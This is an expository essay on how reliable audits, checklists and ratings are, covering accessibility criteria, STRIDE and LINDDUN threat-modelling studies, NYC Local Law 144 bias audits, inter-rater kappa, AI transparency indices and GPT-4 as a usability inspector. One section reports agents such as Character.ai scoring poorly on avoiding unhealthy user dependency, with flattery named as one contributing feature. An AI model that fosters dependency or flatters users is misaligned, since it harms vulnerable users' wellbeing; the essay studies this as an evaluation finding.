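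All these scores depend on treating some set of ratings as correct. They measure how well people apply the guidelines, not how well the guidelines describe the difficulties disabled people face. Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Power and others in which the WCAG 2.0 criteria covered only about half of the problems that blind users encountered.

The two limits multiply. If an audit catches 76% of the problems that the criteria cover, and the criteria cover half of the problems blind users encounter, the audit catches about 38% of those users' problems. This is only a rough illustration, because the figures come from different pages and a good evaluator may report problems that no criterion mentions. But a site could meet every criterion and still leave blind users with half their problems.

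### Security threats that were on the list

Security analysts use lists to think of ways someone could attack a system. A popular one is Microsoft's STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat, including spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering with data, and denial of service (making the system unavailable). The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, looks up which kinds of threat apply to each element, and works through a branching checklist of specific threats for each kind.

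Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, tested STRIDE with 57 master's students in 14 teams. In the first two years of the study, ten teams each spent about 25 hours analysing an online newspaper publishing system that had no security controls yet. Two of the researchers judged the reports. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39.

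The students had a written prompt for each of the 39 threats they missed. The researchers counted a threat as missed if it was in the catalogue, applied to the system, and did not appear in the team's report. One example of a threat was enough, even if it applied to several parts of the system. The researchers found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting, and suspected that the number of threats in the catalogue overwhelmed them. The checklist for denial of service alone had as many as 20 entries, and teams missed almost three times as many threats of that kind as they found.

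Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system, while another found 8 of 60. The first team had chosen the smallest part to analyse, and it also reported 15 incorrect threats, more than any other team. The number of correct threats a team found was not measurably related to the hours it spent. Teams that thought the search was more difficult tended to find more correct threats, perhaps because recognising the difficulty made them work more carefully.

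In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with controls on who could log in and what users could do. These teams did slightly worse, which suggests that the results don't depend on the system being unfinished.

### Privacy threats, and confidence in the result

Privacy is closer to the concerns of an AI audit. LINDDUN, a method developed at KU Leuven in Belgium, adapts STRIDE's approach to seven kinds of privacy threat. These include linkability, where someone can connect separate pieces of data about a person, and unawareness, where people don't know what happens to their data.

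*Privacy Threats in Software Architectures* (2015), by Wuyts, one of LINDDUN's designers, reports a study in which 27 pairs of master's students used the method to analyse a smart-meter system based on a real project. The average pair spent 33 hours and reported about 12 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones.

| Who inspected, and with what list | Thoroughness | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| One novice, WCAG 2.0 | 55% | 56% |
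| Ten student teams, STRIDE, no security controls | 36% | 81% |
| Four student teams, STRIDE, some controls in place | 31% | 76% |
| 27 student pairs, LINDDUN | 56% | 71% |

The threats that students found using the threat lists were valid much more often than the problems that students predicted by inspecting PowerPoint with heuristics, only about a third of which were confirmed by user tests. Specific threats may be easier to judge than general principles, but the standard of proof was also lower. The researchers accepted a threat if it was relevant, consistent with the team's assumptions and described well enough. Nobody tested the threats by attacking the publishing system or observing whether a household lost its privacy. The PowerPoint predictions would probably have scored better if experts had judged them by reading them instead of running user tests.

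The reported thoroughness is likely too high for a different reason. Both studies measured it only against threats the method itself could produce, so a threat outside the catalogue could not count as a miss.

The pairs' findings depended partly on what their teachers had shown them. They were good at finding failures to comply with privacy law and policy, which the lectures and the worked example had covered at length. None of the 27 pairs reported the one detectability threat, where an outsider can tell that something has happened without reading the content. In this system, an outsider might notice that a particular household had sent an alarm. Wuyts thinks the pairs missed it because this kind of threat seldom applies.

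The list also prompted false alarms. One of LINDDUN's categories covers people being unable to deny having done something, which matters to a whistle-blower or a voter. It did not apply to smart meters, because a utility company has to be able to prove what a customer used. Some pairs still reported threats in this category, and all of those reports were wrong. Auditors may feel obliged to write something under every heading on a form.

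Afterwards, 73% of the participants were convinced they had found all the important threats, although the average pair had missed 44% of those in the catalogue. The STRIDE students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. This overconfidence may matter more for an audit than the missed threats, because people stop looking when they think they have found everything.

All these participants were students, and Wuyts excluded teams that had copied the worked example. An earlier trial included people with at least five years' experience of auditing information systems, but it had only three small teams. They reported 18 correct threats and missed 30. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling*, Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues tried a lighter version of the method on local energy communities. They note that few studies describe how such methods are applied in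 practice.

### Three experts without the list

Wuyts also asked three privacy researchers who did not know LINDDUN to analyse the smart-meter system using their own expertise. They worked separately for about a week. Wuyts analysed the same system with LINDDUN, and a security researcher reviewed that analysis.

After Wuyts and colleagues removed duplicates and unrealistic threats, the three experts' lists contained 13, 8 and 9 threats. Of the 24 distinct threats, three were on all three lists and the other 21 were each on only one. The experts' any-two agreement works out at about 18%, lower than in most of the controlled usability studies.

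The three researchers had focused on different risks. One junior researcher concentrated on whether users could stay anonymous when they logged in and when the system stored their data. The other concentrated on what outside companies might learn. Only the senior researcher considered harms to society as well as to individual customers.

The LINDDUN analysis found 22 threats, including 11 that the three experts had missed, and the experts found 13 others. All three experts had thought of inference, which means deducing new facts about people from supposedly anonymous data. LINDDUN's catalogue had no entry for inference or for collecting or sharing more data than the system needed. Wuyts added both to a later version.

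The capture-recapture formula treats these as two samples, of 24 and 22 threats with 11 in common, and estimates a total of 48. The experts and the list together found 35, which would leave 13 that nobody reported. The formula tends to underestimate the total.

This comparison nearly tests experts with and without a list, but the people differed as well as the method. The LINDDUN analyst had helped to invent the method, knew the system well, and took part in deciding which of the experts' threats were acceptable. A fairer test would give the same list to half of a group of similar experts. Still, the result suggests that using a list leads to different mistakes than relying on unprompted experts, because the list left out whole kinds of threat that its designers had not thought of, while the experts missed threats outside their own interests.

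### What a fairness checklist can claim

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) warned that people may misuse responsible-AI checklists unless the lists fit the needs of those who build the systems, so they designed a checklist with 48 practitioners.

The study predates today's AI agents, but its conclusions about using a checklist inside a company are still relevant. Madaio and colleagues concluded that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of individual employees who were already pressing for fairness. They also thought that a company's culture might determine whether the checklist worked. They did not measure whether teams with the checklist noticed more harms than teams without it.

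The finished *AI Fairness Checklist* includes a reminder that people belong to overlapping groups, and that considering each group separately may hide harms. A benefits model could have acceptable error rates for women and for older people and still wrongly refuse a large share of older women. An auditor who had not read this advice might check only the first two error rates. Auditors who have the checklist may still skip the advice, as the STRIDE teams skipped most of their specific prompts.

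Later work by some of the same researchers, *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021), cites earlier findings that practitioners often use fairness tools differently from how the designers intended, partly because of how their organisations work. A checklist meant for every kind of system may also be too general for any of them. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues) examines how practitioners might adapt a fairness checklist to their own work. Adapting a list should make its questions more relevant, but two teams may then no longer be answering the same questions, and a team can drop the ones it would rather not answer.

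### Reading a code of ethics

A code of ethics is less demanding than a checklist because nobody has to record an answer to each item. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each required an ethical decision. They explicitly told some participants to consider the code.

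This instruction made no apparent difference to the answers people gave, Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the university where the researchers worked.

The code may still have a small effect that an experiment of this size could miss. Participants also reported only what they would do, and they might act differently under a deadline. The scenarios gave them the ethical problem, while an auditor has to notice it first. A list of principles could help people notice problems even if it doesn't change their decisions, but the study didn't test this.

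Examples may be more persuasive than principles. According to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research, the researchers also found that participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample for this comparison was very small, and people who follow such news may already care more about ethics. In an audit, reading about an agency that left its appeals unread might prompt an auditor to ask about appeals sooner than the word "contestability" would.

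### Three evaluators and nine AI agents

Researchers have now extended heuristic evaluation to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 principles from a review of 106 papers. Some resemble ordinary usability heuristics, such as telling users in advance what the agent can do. Others concern values, such as leaving people in control and preventing unhealthy dependency.

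Three evaluators, apparently members of the research team, then inspected nine agents, including ChatGPT, the coding agent Claude Code and the companion service Character.ai. They spent about an hour and a half on each agent, acting first as a new user and then as a returning one. For each principle, they decided whether it applied, noted examples of the agent following or violating it, and gave a rating from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). They rated the agents separately, then met to resolve disagreements and revise unclearly worded principles.

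ChatGPT had the highest average, at +1.14, and Character.ai the lowest, at −0.36. The nine agents did especially badly on the principle about unhealthy dependency, averaging −1.22.

Zhu and colleagues present this as an early demonstration. It shows that people can apply the principles to real products and find faults, but not how reliably they do so. The paper doesn't report how often the evaluators disagreed before their meeting, and its chart shows only one evaluator's ratings. ChatGPT's average rating was half a point higher than that of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, a lead that would disappear if seven of ChatGPT's 14 ratings were one point lower. The professional usability evaluators described earlier often differed by more than one step on how serious a problem was. The evaluators in this study had also helped write the principles, so outsiders might agree less.

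The study did not test the findings with users either, which matters for problems such as dependency. An hour and a half is too short to become dependent on a companion chatbot, so the evaluators presumably judged features that could encourage dependency, such as flattery. Researchers would have to follow users for months to find out whether those features harm people.

Short inspections also make it hard to see how an agent handles failure. One principle is that an agent should respond differently to different kinds of failure, and the evaluators judged it applicable to only four of the nine agents. Zhu and colleagues explain that it is difficult to observe an agent recovering from failure without staging the failure. Marking the principle "not applicable" on an audit form would suggest that the agent has no such duty, when the auditor may never have seen it fail.

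Products with similar average scores can pose different risks. Consensus, a search engine for academic papers, scored −0.31, almost the same as Character.ai, but few people would expect the two to pose similar risks to a lonely teenager. Zhu and colleagues argue that some principles, including the one on dependency, should be mandatory. They also suggest more concrete tests, such as whether a user can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect what an agent does. Evaluators would probably agree more on those questions than on whether an agent "negotiates" control.

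### When the checklist recommends the wrong test

A checklist can also give bad instructions. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, surveyed AI governance tools published by governments and international organisations, from questionnaires and scoring systems to testing software. They found that some of the tools include "off-label, unsuitable, or out-of-context" uses of measurement methods. "Off-label" is a medical term for prescribing a drug for a purpose that the regulator has not approved.

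Suppose the benefits agency's checklist requires auditors to confirm that the model refuses men and women at the same rate. If the benefit is for a condition that affects women more severely, a larger share of the women who apply may qualify. Equal refusal rates could then mean that the model is turning away many women who are entitled to the money. Every competent auditor would calculate the same rates and tick the same box, so hiring more auditors would not reveal the mistake.

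Kaye and Dixon warn that ineffective tools can create a false sense of confidence, and that scores are especially easy to misread when the documentation is poor. They recommend that the bodies that publish governance tools document and review them, and check for conflicts of interest. Part of that review could follow Power's accessibility experiment, which compared the guidelines with the problems that blind people had. The publisher of an AI checklist could count how many of the harms in complaints and court cases its items would have caught.

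### Are checklists really for starting a discussion?

Supporters of responsible-AI checklists could object that detection rates are the wrong measure, because a checklist is useful for getting a team to talk about harm and decide who is responsible for preventing it. Madaio and colleagues, for example, hope that checklists will lead to regular processes and stronger advocates.

Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues tested how much discussion helps people find accessibility problems. Twenty novices assessed a web page on their own, then met in random pairs to revise their assessments and agree on a joint one. After discussion, the share of true problems found rose by 8%, with no significant change in false alarms. But the pairs still missed 35% of the true problems, compared with 22% for two novices in the earlier study whose reports the researchers had simply combined. The comparison is rough because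 the studies used different people, though the pages were the same. A likely reason for the gap is that one person can talk another out of a correct finding, whereas a combined list keeps it.

Discussion can also raise issues that nobody found alone. Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Følstad in which 25% of the usability issues from group discussions were new. The groups also discarded 25% of the issues that individuals had found, mostly ones they considered minor. The same paper cites another study in which 11 usability experts inspected a website separately and then compared notes. Their findings overlapped by only 9% on average, yet the experts felt that they agreed.

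The last year of the STRIDE study provides the best support for the defence. The four teams wrote security requirements before and after using the threat list. Beforehand, all four neglected how the system should check a user's identity, although their instructions had asked for this, and none mentioned who should be allowed to delete information. Afterwards they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and proof to customers that they had reached the real site. The exercise improved their plans even though they had missed more than two thirds of the listed threats.

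Scandariato and colleagues studied four teams without a comparison group, so their observations are preliminary. The teams had spent many more hours on the system by then, and might have improved without the checklist. But a checklist used during design can do some good even when people apply it badly, because they can prevent the threats they do notice.

None of these studies measured whether a checklist makes someone take responsibility. It might do so where the person named has the authority and money to act. If the agency's list makes a manager responsible for appeals but provides no budget for staff, the manager can discuss the right to human review and tick the item without changing how appeals are handled.

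Defending checklists as a way to start a discussion also gives up the claim that matters most to outsiders, that a completed checklist shows whether the team found the harms. The checklist records only that the discussion took place, so a regulator or claimant can't tell from it which harms the team missed. Even the students who missed almost half of the privacy threats would have filled it in confidently.

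## What happens when real AI systems and companies are audited or rated?

New York City has required employers to publish audits of their hiring software since July 2023, so it is one of the few places where outsiders can see how different AI auditors apply the same rule. The rule, Local Law 144, covers automated tools that score job candidates or choose which ones advance. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

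### What a bias audit calculates

For a tool that chooses candidates, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool advances. The groups are the sexes, racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of the two. The auditor then compares each group with the one that did best:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

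Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 45 of the women. The impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 for women. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 for women can still comply with Local Law 144 by publishing the summary and notifying candidates, although it may be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

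Some tools give each candidate a score instead. For these, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates, and calculates the ratios from those shares.

Two auditors with the same applicant records should get the same ratios, but most items on AI checklists require far more judgment than this calculation.

### Eleven auditors, one rule

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites for audit reports and found only 13 different ones, according to *Auditing the Audits* by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues.

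The number is low partly because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues named "null compliance".

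Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six, spent hundreds of hours on a longer search and collected 44 reports published by November 2024, containing 116 audits by 11 auditors. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants. Some employers erased earlier results by posting each new audit at the same web address. The team found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year.

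The auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. An impact ratio can't be higher than 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that was. This was generally because auditors differed on which groups to consider when looking for the highest rate. Suppose a very small group has a selection rate of 60% and the next highest rate is 50%. An auditor who divides by 50% but still reports the small group's result will give that group a ratio of 1.2. The choice also changes the other groups' ratios. A group with a rate of 42% gets a ratio of 0.84 if the auditor divides by 50% and 0.70 if the auditor divides by 60%, so it passes the four-fifths rule only in the first case.

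Auditors had even more latitude in choosing data. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, which are records from real use of the tool. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records, and the researchers couldn't identify the kind of data in the remaining 9%. The law does not specify what test data should look like. In some audits, the auditor used a random number generator to score fictitious applicants. With enough random scores, every group will do about equally well, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

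The law lets auditors pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool. Employers set their own pass marks and hire for different jobs, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no information about its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooled data may explain this, and the law permits pooling. But a reader of all four reports might think four separate audits had reached the same result, when there may have been only one.

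At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which Gerchick and colleagues also cite, that 96% of the ratios in Wright's 13 reports were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so an auditor who compared only men and women would have missed them all.

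### What the figures leave out

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. At least some applicants were left out for this reason in 83% of the audits, and in several they far outnumbered the applicants who were counted.

Suppose another 40 people applied for the job in the earlier example without stating their sex, and all 40 were women. If the tool rejected all of them, the selection rate for women would be 45/140, or 32%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.64. If the tool advanced all of them, the rate would be 85/140, or 61%, and the ratio would rise to 1.21. The published figure of 0.9 could therefore come from a tool that clearly disadvantages women or from one that favours them.

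Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for every audit that gave the number of missing applicants. In 70% of cases, the true ratio could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes the extreme case, in which everyone with missing information belonged to the same group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. The published ratios are therefore much less certain than they look, though neither figure estimates how many tools are biased.

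Using the median to audit scoring tools can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an automated test, and half of each group score above the median. An auditor who follows the rule correctly will report an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

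The required audit also does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, and it examines each tool separately from the people and other software involved in the decision. Auditors sometimes left out information that the law requires. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool.

Some auditors gave a verdict despite these gaps. One auditing firm said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic information for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool in any respect. Local Law 144 doesn't require a verdict, so the firm chose its own standard for passing.

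### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose staff audit public bodies, published an assessment of the department's work up to June of that year. According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed published bias audits from 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

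The state auditors reported problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how the company had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They wrote for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out such bias audits and so has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

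The any-two agreement between the two reviews is at most 1/17, or 6%, if the department's one case is among the 17, and zero if it isn't. That is as low as the agreement between the usability teams that chose their own tasks and test users, even though both reviewers here examined the same companies for compliance with the same law. The 17 are only potential violations, so we can't calculate how thorough the department was. But even if only eight are real, the department missed at least seven.

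Lack of expertise is one likely reason. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence". DLA Piper reports that when the department reviewed the 32 companies, it didn't ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for help or use its own "Enforcement Workbook" for deciding whether a company had broken the law. The comparison therefore can't show whether the workbook is any good.

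Both reviews may also have examined the wrong companies. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified employers with published bias audits. The list therefore left out employers who ignored the law and published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, and Mayuga testified that it had not received many. When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but if most complaints don't reach it, it will see little evidence even if violations are common.

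According to Timko and Schmidt, the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and sometimes ask for a demonstration of the tool. It would not investigate why so few people complain, set up a process to look for unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had identified. Without that last investigation, the city won't learn which of the two reviews was more accurate.

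### What changed in 2026

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the city has given the department more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that Levine has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, from October, reports that his strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

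These changes make stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but they don't show that it has happened. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that compliance could tighten quickly "if" the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. More staff would let the department review more than 32 companies. To find more of the violations at each company, the staff would also have to use the workbook or ask someone with technical knowledge.

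Other states have chosen different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, so a discriminatory result is itself a violation. Connecticut will require employers to notify people about such tools from October 2027 but will not require bias audits. When someone sues for discrimination, however, its courts may consider whether the employer tested for bias. This gives employers there a reason to test, but also a reason to choose a test they expect to pass.

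### Two assessors and the same files

The Comptroller's comparison gives only a rough idea of how well two reviewers agree, because the department and the state auditors may have worked differently. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a more controlled test. Two assessors independently scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM, giving 30 scores per assessor. The controls included limits on how often someone can use a service, scans for known vulnerabilities, and plans for responding to an incident. Scores ranged from 0 (missing) to 3 (strongest).

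The test removed many of the usual reasons for disagreement. Both assessors had a written scoring guide, looked at the same frozen version of each project, and could use only the files that the researchers had listed for each control. Even so, they gave the same score in only 18 of the 30 cases (60%). Their scores were within one level of each other in 29 cases (97%).

Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, because both assessors gave many zeros. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

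kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two assessors always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. The two auditors in the first section, who each failed 10 of 100 items at random, would agree on about 82% of items but have a kappa of about 0. Chance agreement, calculated from the scores that Huang and colleagues published, is 32%. The assessors actually agreed 60% of the time, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or 0.41, which is about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

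This version of kappa penalizes a difference between 0 and 1 as much as a difference between 0 and 3. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On this four-level scale, linear weights give two thirds of the credit for scores one level apart and one third for scores two levels apart. Quadratic weights give eight ninths and five ninths.

| Credit for near misses | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
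|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 32.0% | 0.41 |
| Linear weights | 85.6% | 65.4% | 0.58 |
| Quadratic weights | 94.4% | 79.6% | 0.73 |

All three rows describe the same 30 pairs of scores. Huang and colleagues fairly describe the weighted results as moderate to substantial agreement, but an audit firm could make its assessors look much more consistent by reporting only the last row. The 97% can also mislead, since the assessors would have come within one level of each other about 68% of the time by chance.

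Partial credit also assumes every step on the scale matters equally, but in an audit the step from 0 to 1 usually matters most, because it separates a missing control from a weak one. In 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other gave a higher score, so they disagreed about whether the control existed.

Counting each 0 as a reported problem lets us compare the result with the usability studies. The first assessor reported 13 missing controls and the second reported 12, with 9 in common, so their any-two agreement is 9/16, or 56%. That is somewhat higher than the roughly 40% typical of evaluators who watch the same recordings. However, agreement was 38% for KServe and 75% for vLLM, and with only two assessors the average could easily have been higher or lower.

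### Described, but not shown to operate

The assessors disagreed mostly where a project's documentation described a control but the files contained no separate evidence of it. The largest gap was over vulnerability scanning in KServe, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. Huang and colleagues explain that a project may say it scans its code without having an automatic check that blocks unsafe code. The assessor then has to decide whether the description is enough. The two auditors of the benefits agency had the same disagreement about the appeal form.

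The assessors settled disputes by looking at the evidence again together, and they kept the lower score if it was still ambiguous. Other assessors could easily follow this rule, and it gives projects a reason to publish better evidence. But the lower score may still be wrong. For example, a project that runs its scans on a private server would get a 0 for a control that works.

Huang and colleagues designed their framework to make assessments repeatable. A program uses the scores to calculate how feasible each of 54 kinds of attack would be. The researchers proved several properties of the program, including that a higher score for a control never increases an attack's calculated feasibility. But the proof takes the scores as given, so two assessors who enter different scores can get different results even if the program works correctly. Huang and colleagues expect the effect to be small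 because most of the differences were only one level. This may be too optimistic, since the program rates an attack as most feasible whenever a single core defence is missing, and the assessors disagreed seven times about whether something was missing.

The full framework has 62 controls. The test used only the 15 that an assessor can check in a public code repository, because evidence for many of the others is in places such as internal design documents, supplier records and reports of incident exercises. Governance auditors work mainly with documents like these, which tend to describe what an organisation intends to do, so assessors might agree less about them than about the code.

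### Rating the companies behind the models

Public ratings apply similar lists to whole companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before (Stanford, 2025).

This doesn't necessarily mean that the companies had become more secretive, because the researchers had changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to meet. They had also added four companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney). The newcomers can hardly explain the whole drop, because if the other nine had still averaged 58, the four would have had to score about zero to bring the average down to 40. It is impossible to tell from the averages how much of the rest comes from the stricter indicators and how much from the companies'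 behaviour. To find out, someone would have to score the same companies in both years with the same indicators.

The index measures disclosure, so a company could get a high score by fully describing poor safety practices. In the AI Safety Index, run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts grades companies on how well they manage the risks of their systems. A company could therefore do well on one index and badly on the other even if both were scored correctly.

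Investors have had this difficulty for longer with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six rating agencies and traced their disagreements to differences in scope (which topics they cover), measurement (how they judge each topic) and weight (how much each topic counts). Suppose one rater gives the benefits agency 80 out of 100 for privacy and 20 for appeals, with an average of 50. A second rater could reach a higher score in any of these ways:

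| What the second rater does differently | Privacy | Appeals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: leaves out appeals | 80 | not rated | 80 |
| Measurement: checks for an appeal form instead of decided appeals | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| Weight: counts privacy three times as much as appeals | 80 | 20 | 65 |

In the sustainability ratings, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Measurement differences are also the hardest for readers to correct. If both raters publish their scores for each topic, anyone can change the weights or compare only the topics that both cover. But if one rater gives appeals a 20 and the other gives it a 90, readers have to go back to the evidence to find out which score to believe.

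Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave that company on particular topics. If people who rate AI developers are influenced in the same way, their scores on a hundred indicators are not a hundred independent judgments. For example, they might give the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous items only to companies they think well of. Scorers could reduce this effect by judging documents without knowing which company wrote them, although that is difficult when the documents name the product throughout.

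Readers also need to know who did the scoring and what connections the scorers have. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) discloses that contributor Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. It adds that the team had finalised all the scores by then and that Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

Such disclosures are uncommon in evaluations of AI systems. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) examined 24 evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. Gerchick and colleagues found that the New York bias audits also typically didn't state how much access the auditor had, although in earlier interviews some auditors had described serious trouble getting the data they needed. If one auditor of the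 benefits agency reports an unstaffed review unit and another doesn't, a reader needs this information to tell whether the second auditor was careless or never got to see the decisions.

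## Can language models serve as extra evaluators?

Extra evaluators find more problems, but each one has to be paid. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can inspect a screen in seconds for very little money. Many models now also accept images, so they can work from the same screenshots as a person.

### Turning a model into an inspector

In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to evaluate a phone app by applying Nielsen's ten heuristics to screenshots of someone using it. Much of the first output was praise, such as a remark that the icons were intuitive. The researchers then asked for a reason and a severity rating for every violation, which produced actual criticisms. They also told GPT-4 that the screenshots were in order, so that it would compare one screen with the next. The answers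 were now so long that they broke off, so the researchers split the heuristics into two requests of five. They then merged duplicates, because GPT-4 had reported a problem with the same progress bar on five screens in a row.

Every version of the prompt required at least two problems per heuristic. This makes false alarms more likely, because an app may not violate some heuristics at all.

In *Investigating Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Usability Evaluation*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2025) put only one criterion in each prompt to reduce invented problems, then gave each user task the worst severity rating of any of its screens. This stops a serious problem from disappearing in an average, but a single false alarm can make a harmless task look critical. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025) supplied a website's source code instead of pictures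 so that developers could use the method early.

The format of the input affects a language model's ratings. *Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality* (2026) compared three models' ratings of 15,000 mobile screens, once from the image and once from a list of the screen's elements. Ratings of the same screen differed substantially between the two formats. Two auditors using the same model and checklist could therefore get different answers if they uploaded the same material in different formats.

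### What the 2025 studies found

Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-4 with experienced freelance evaluators on a rental app and a language-learning app, with five freelancers per app. GPT-4 found 73% of the problems in the first app and 77% in the second. The average freelancer found 18% and 17%, and the five freelancers on each app together found 57% and 63%. The freelancers' performance declined from task to task, while GPT-4's did not.

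GPT-4 raised many more false alarms than the freelancers. Of its 279 distinct reports, 95 were not problems, compared with 9 of the freelancers' 156. One of GPT-4's false alarms was about the phone's own Wi-Fi symbol.

*Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favorable result with a newer model. Three experts had already found 66 problems in a Brazilian government website about mining. GPT-4o inspected 20 screenshots of the site and produced 111 reports, of which 43 were duplicates and 27 were false alarms. Of the remaining 41 problems, 14 were on the experts' list and 27 were new.

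Even the count of 14 matches was generous. For example, the researchers matched GPT-4o's comment about inconsistent search fields with an expert's question about why the site had a country filter when it covered only Brazil.

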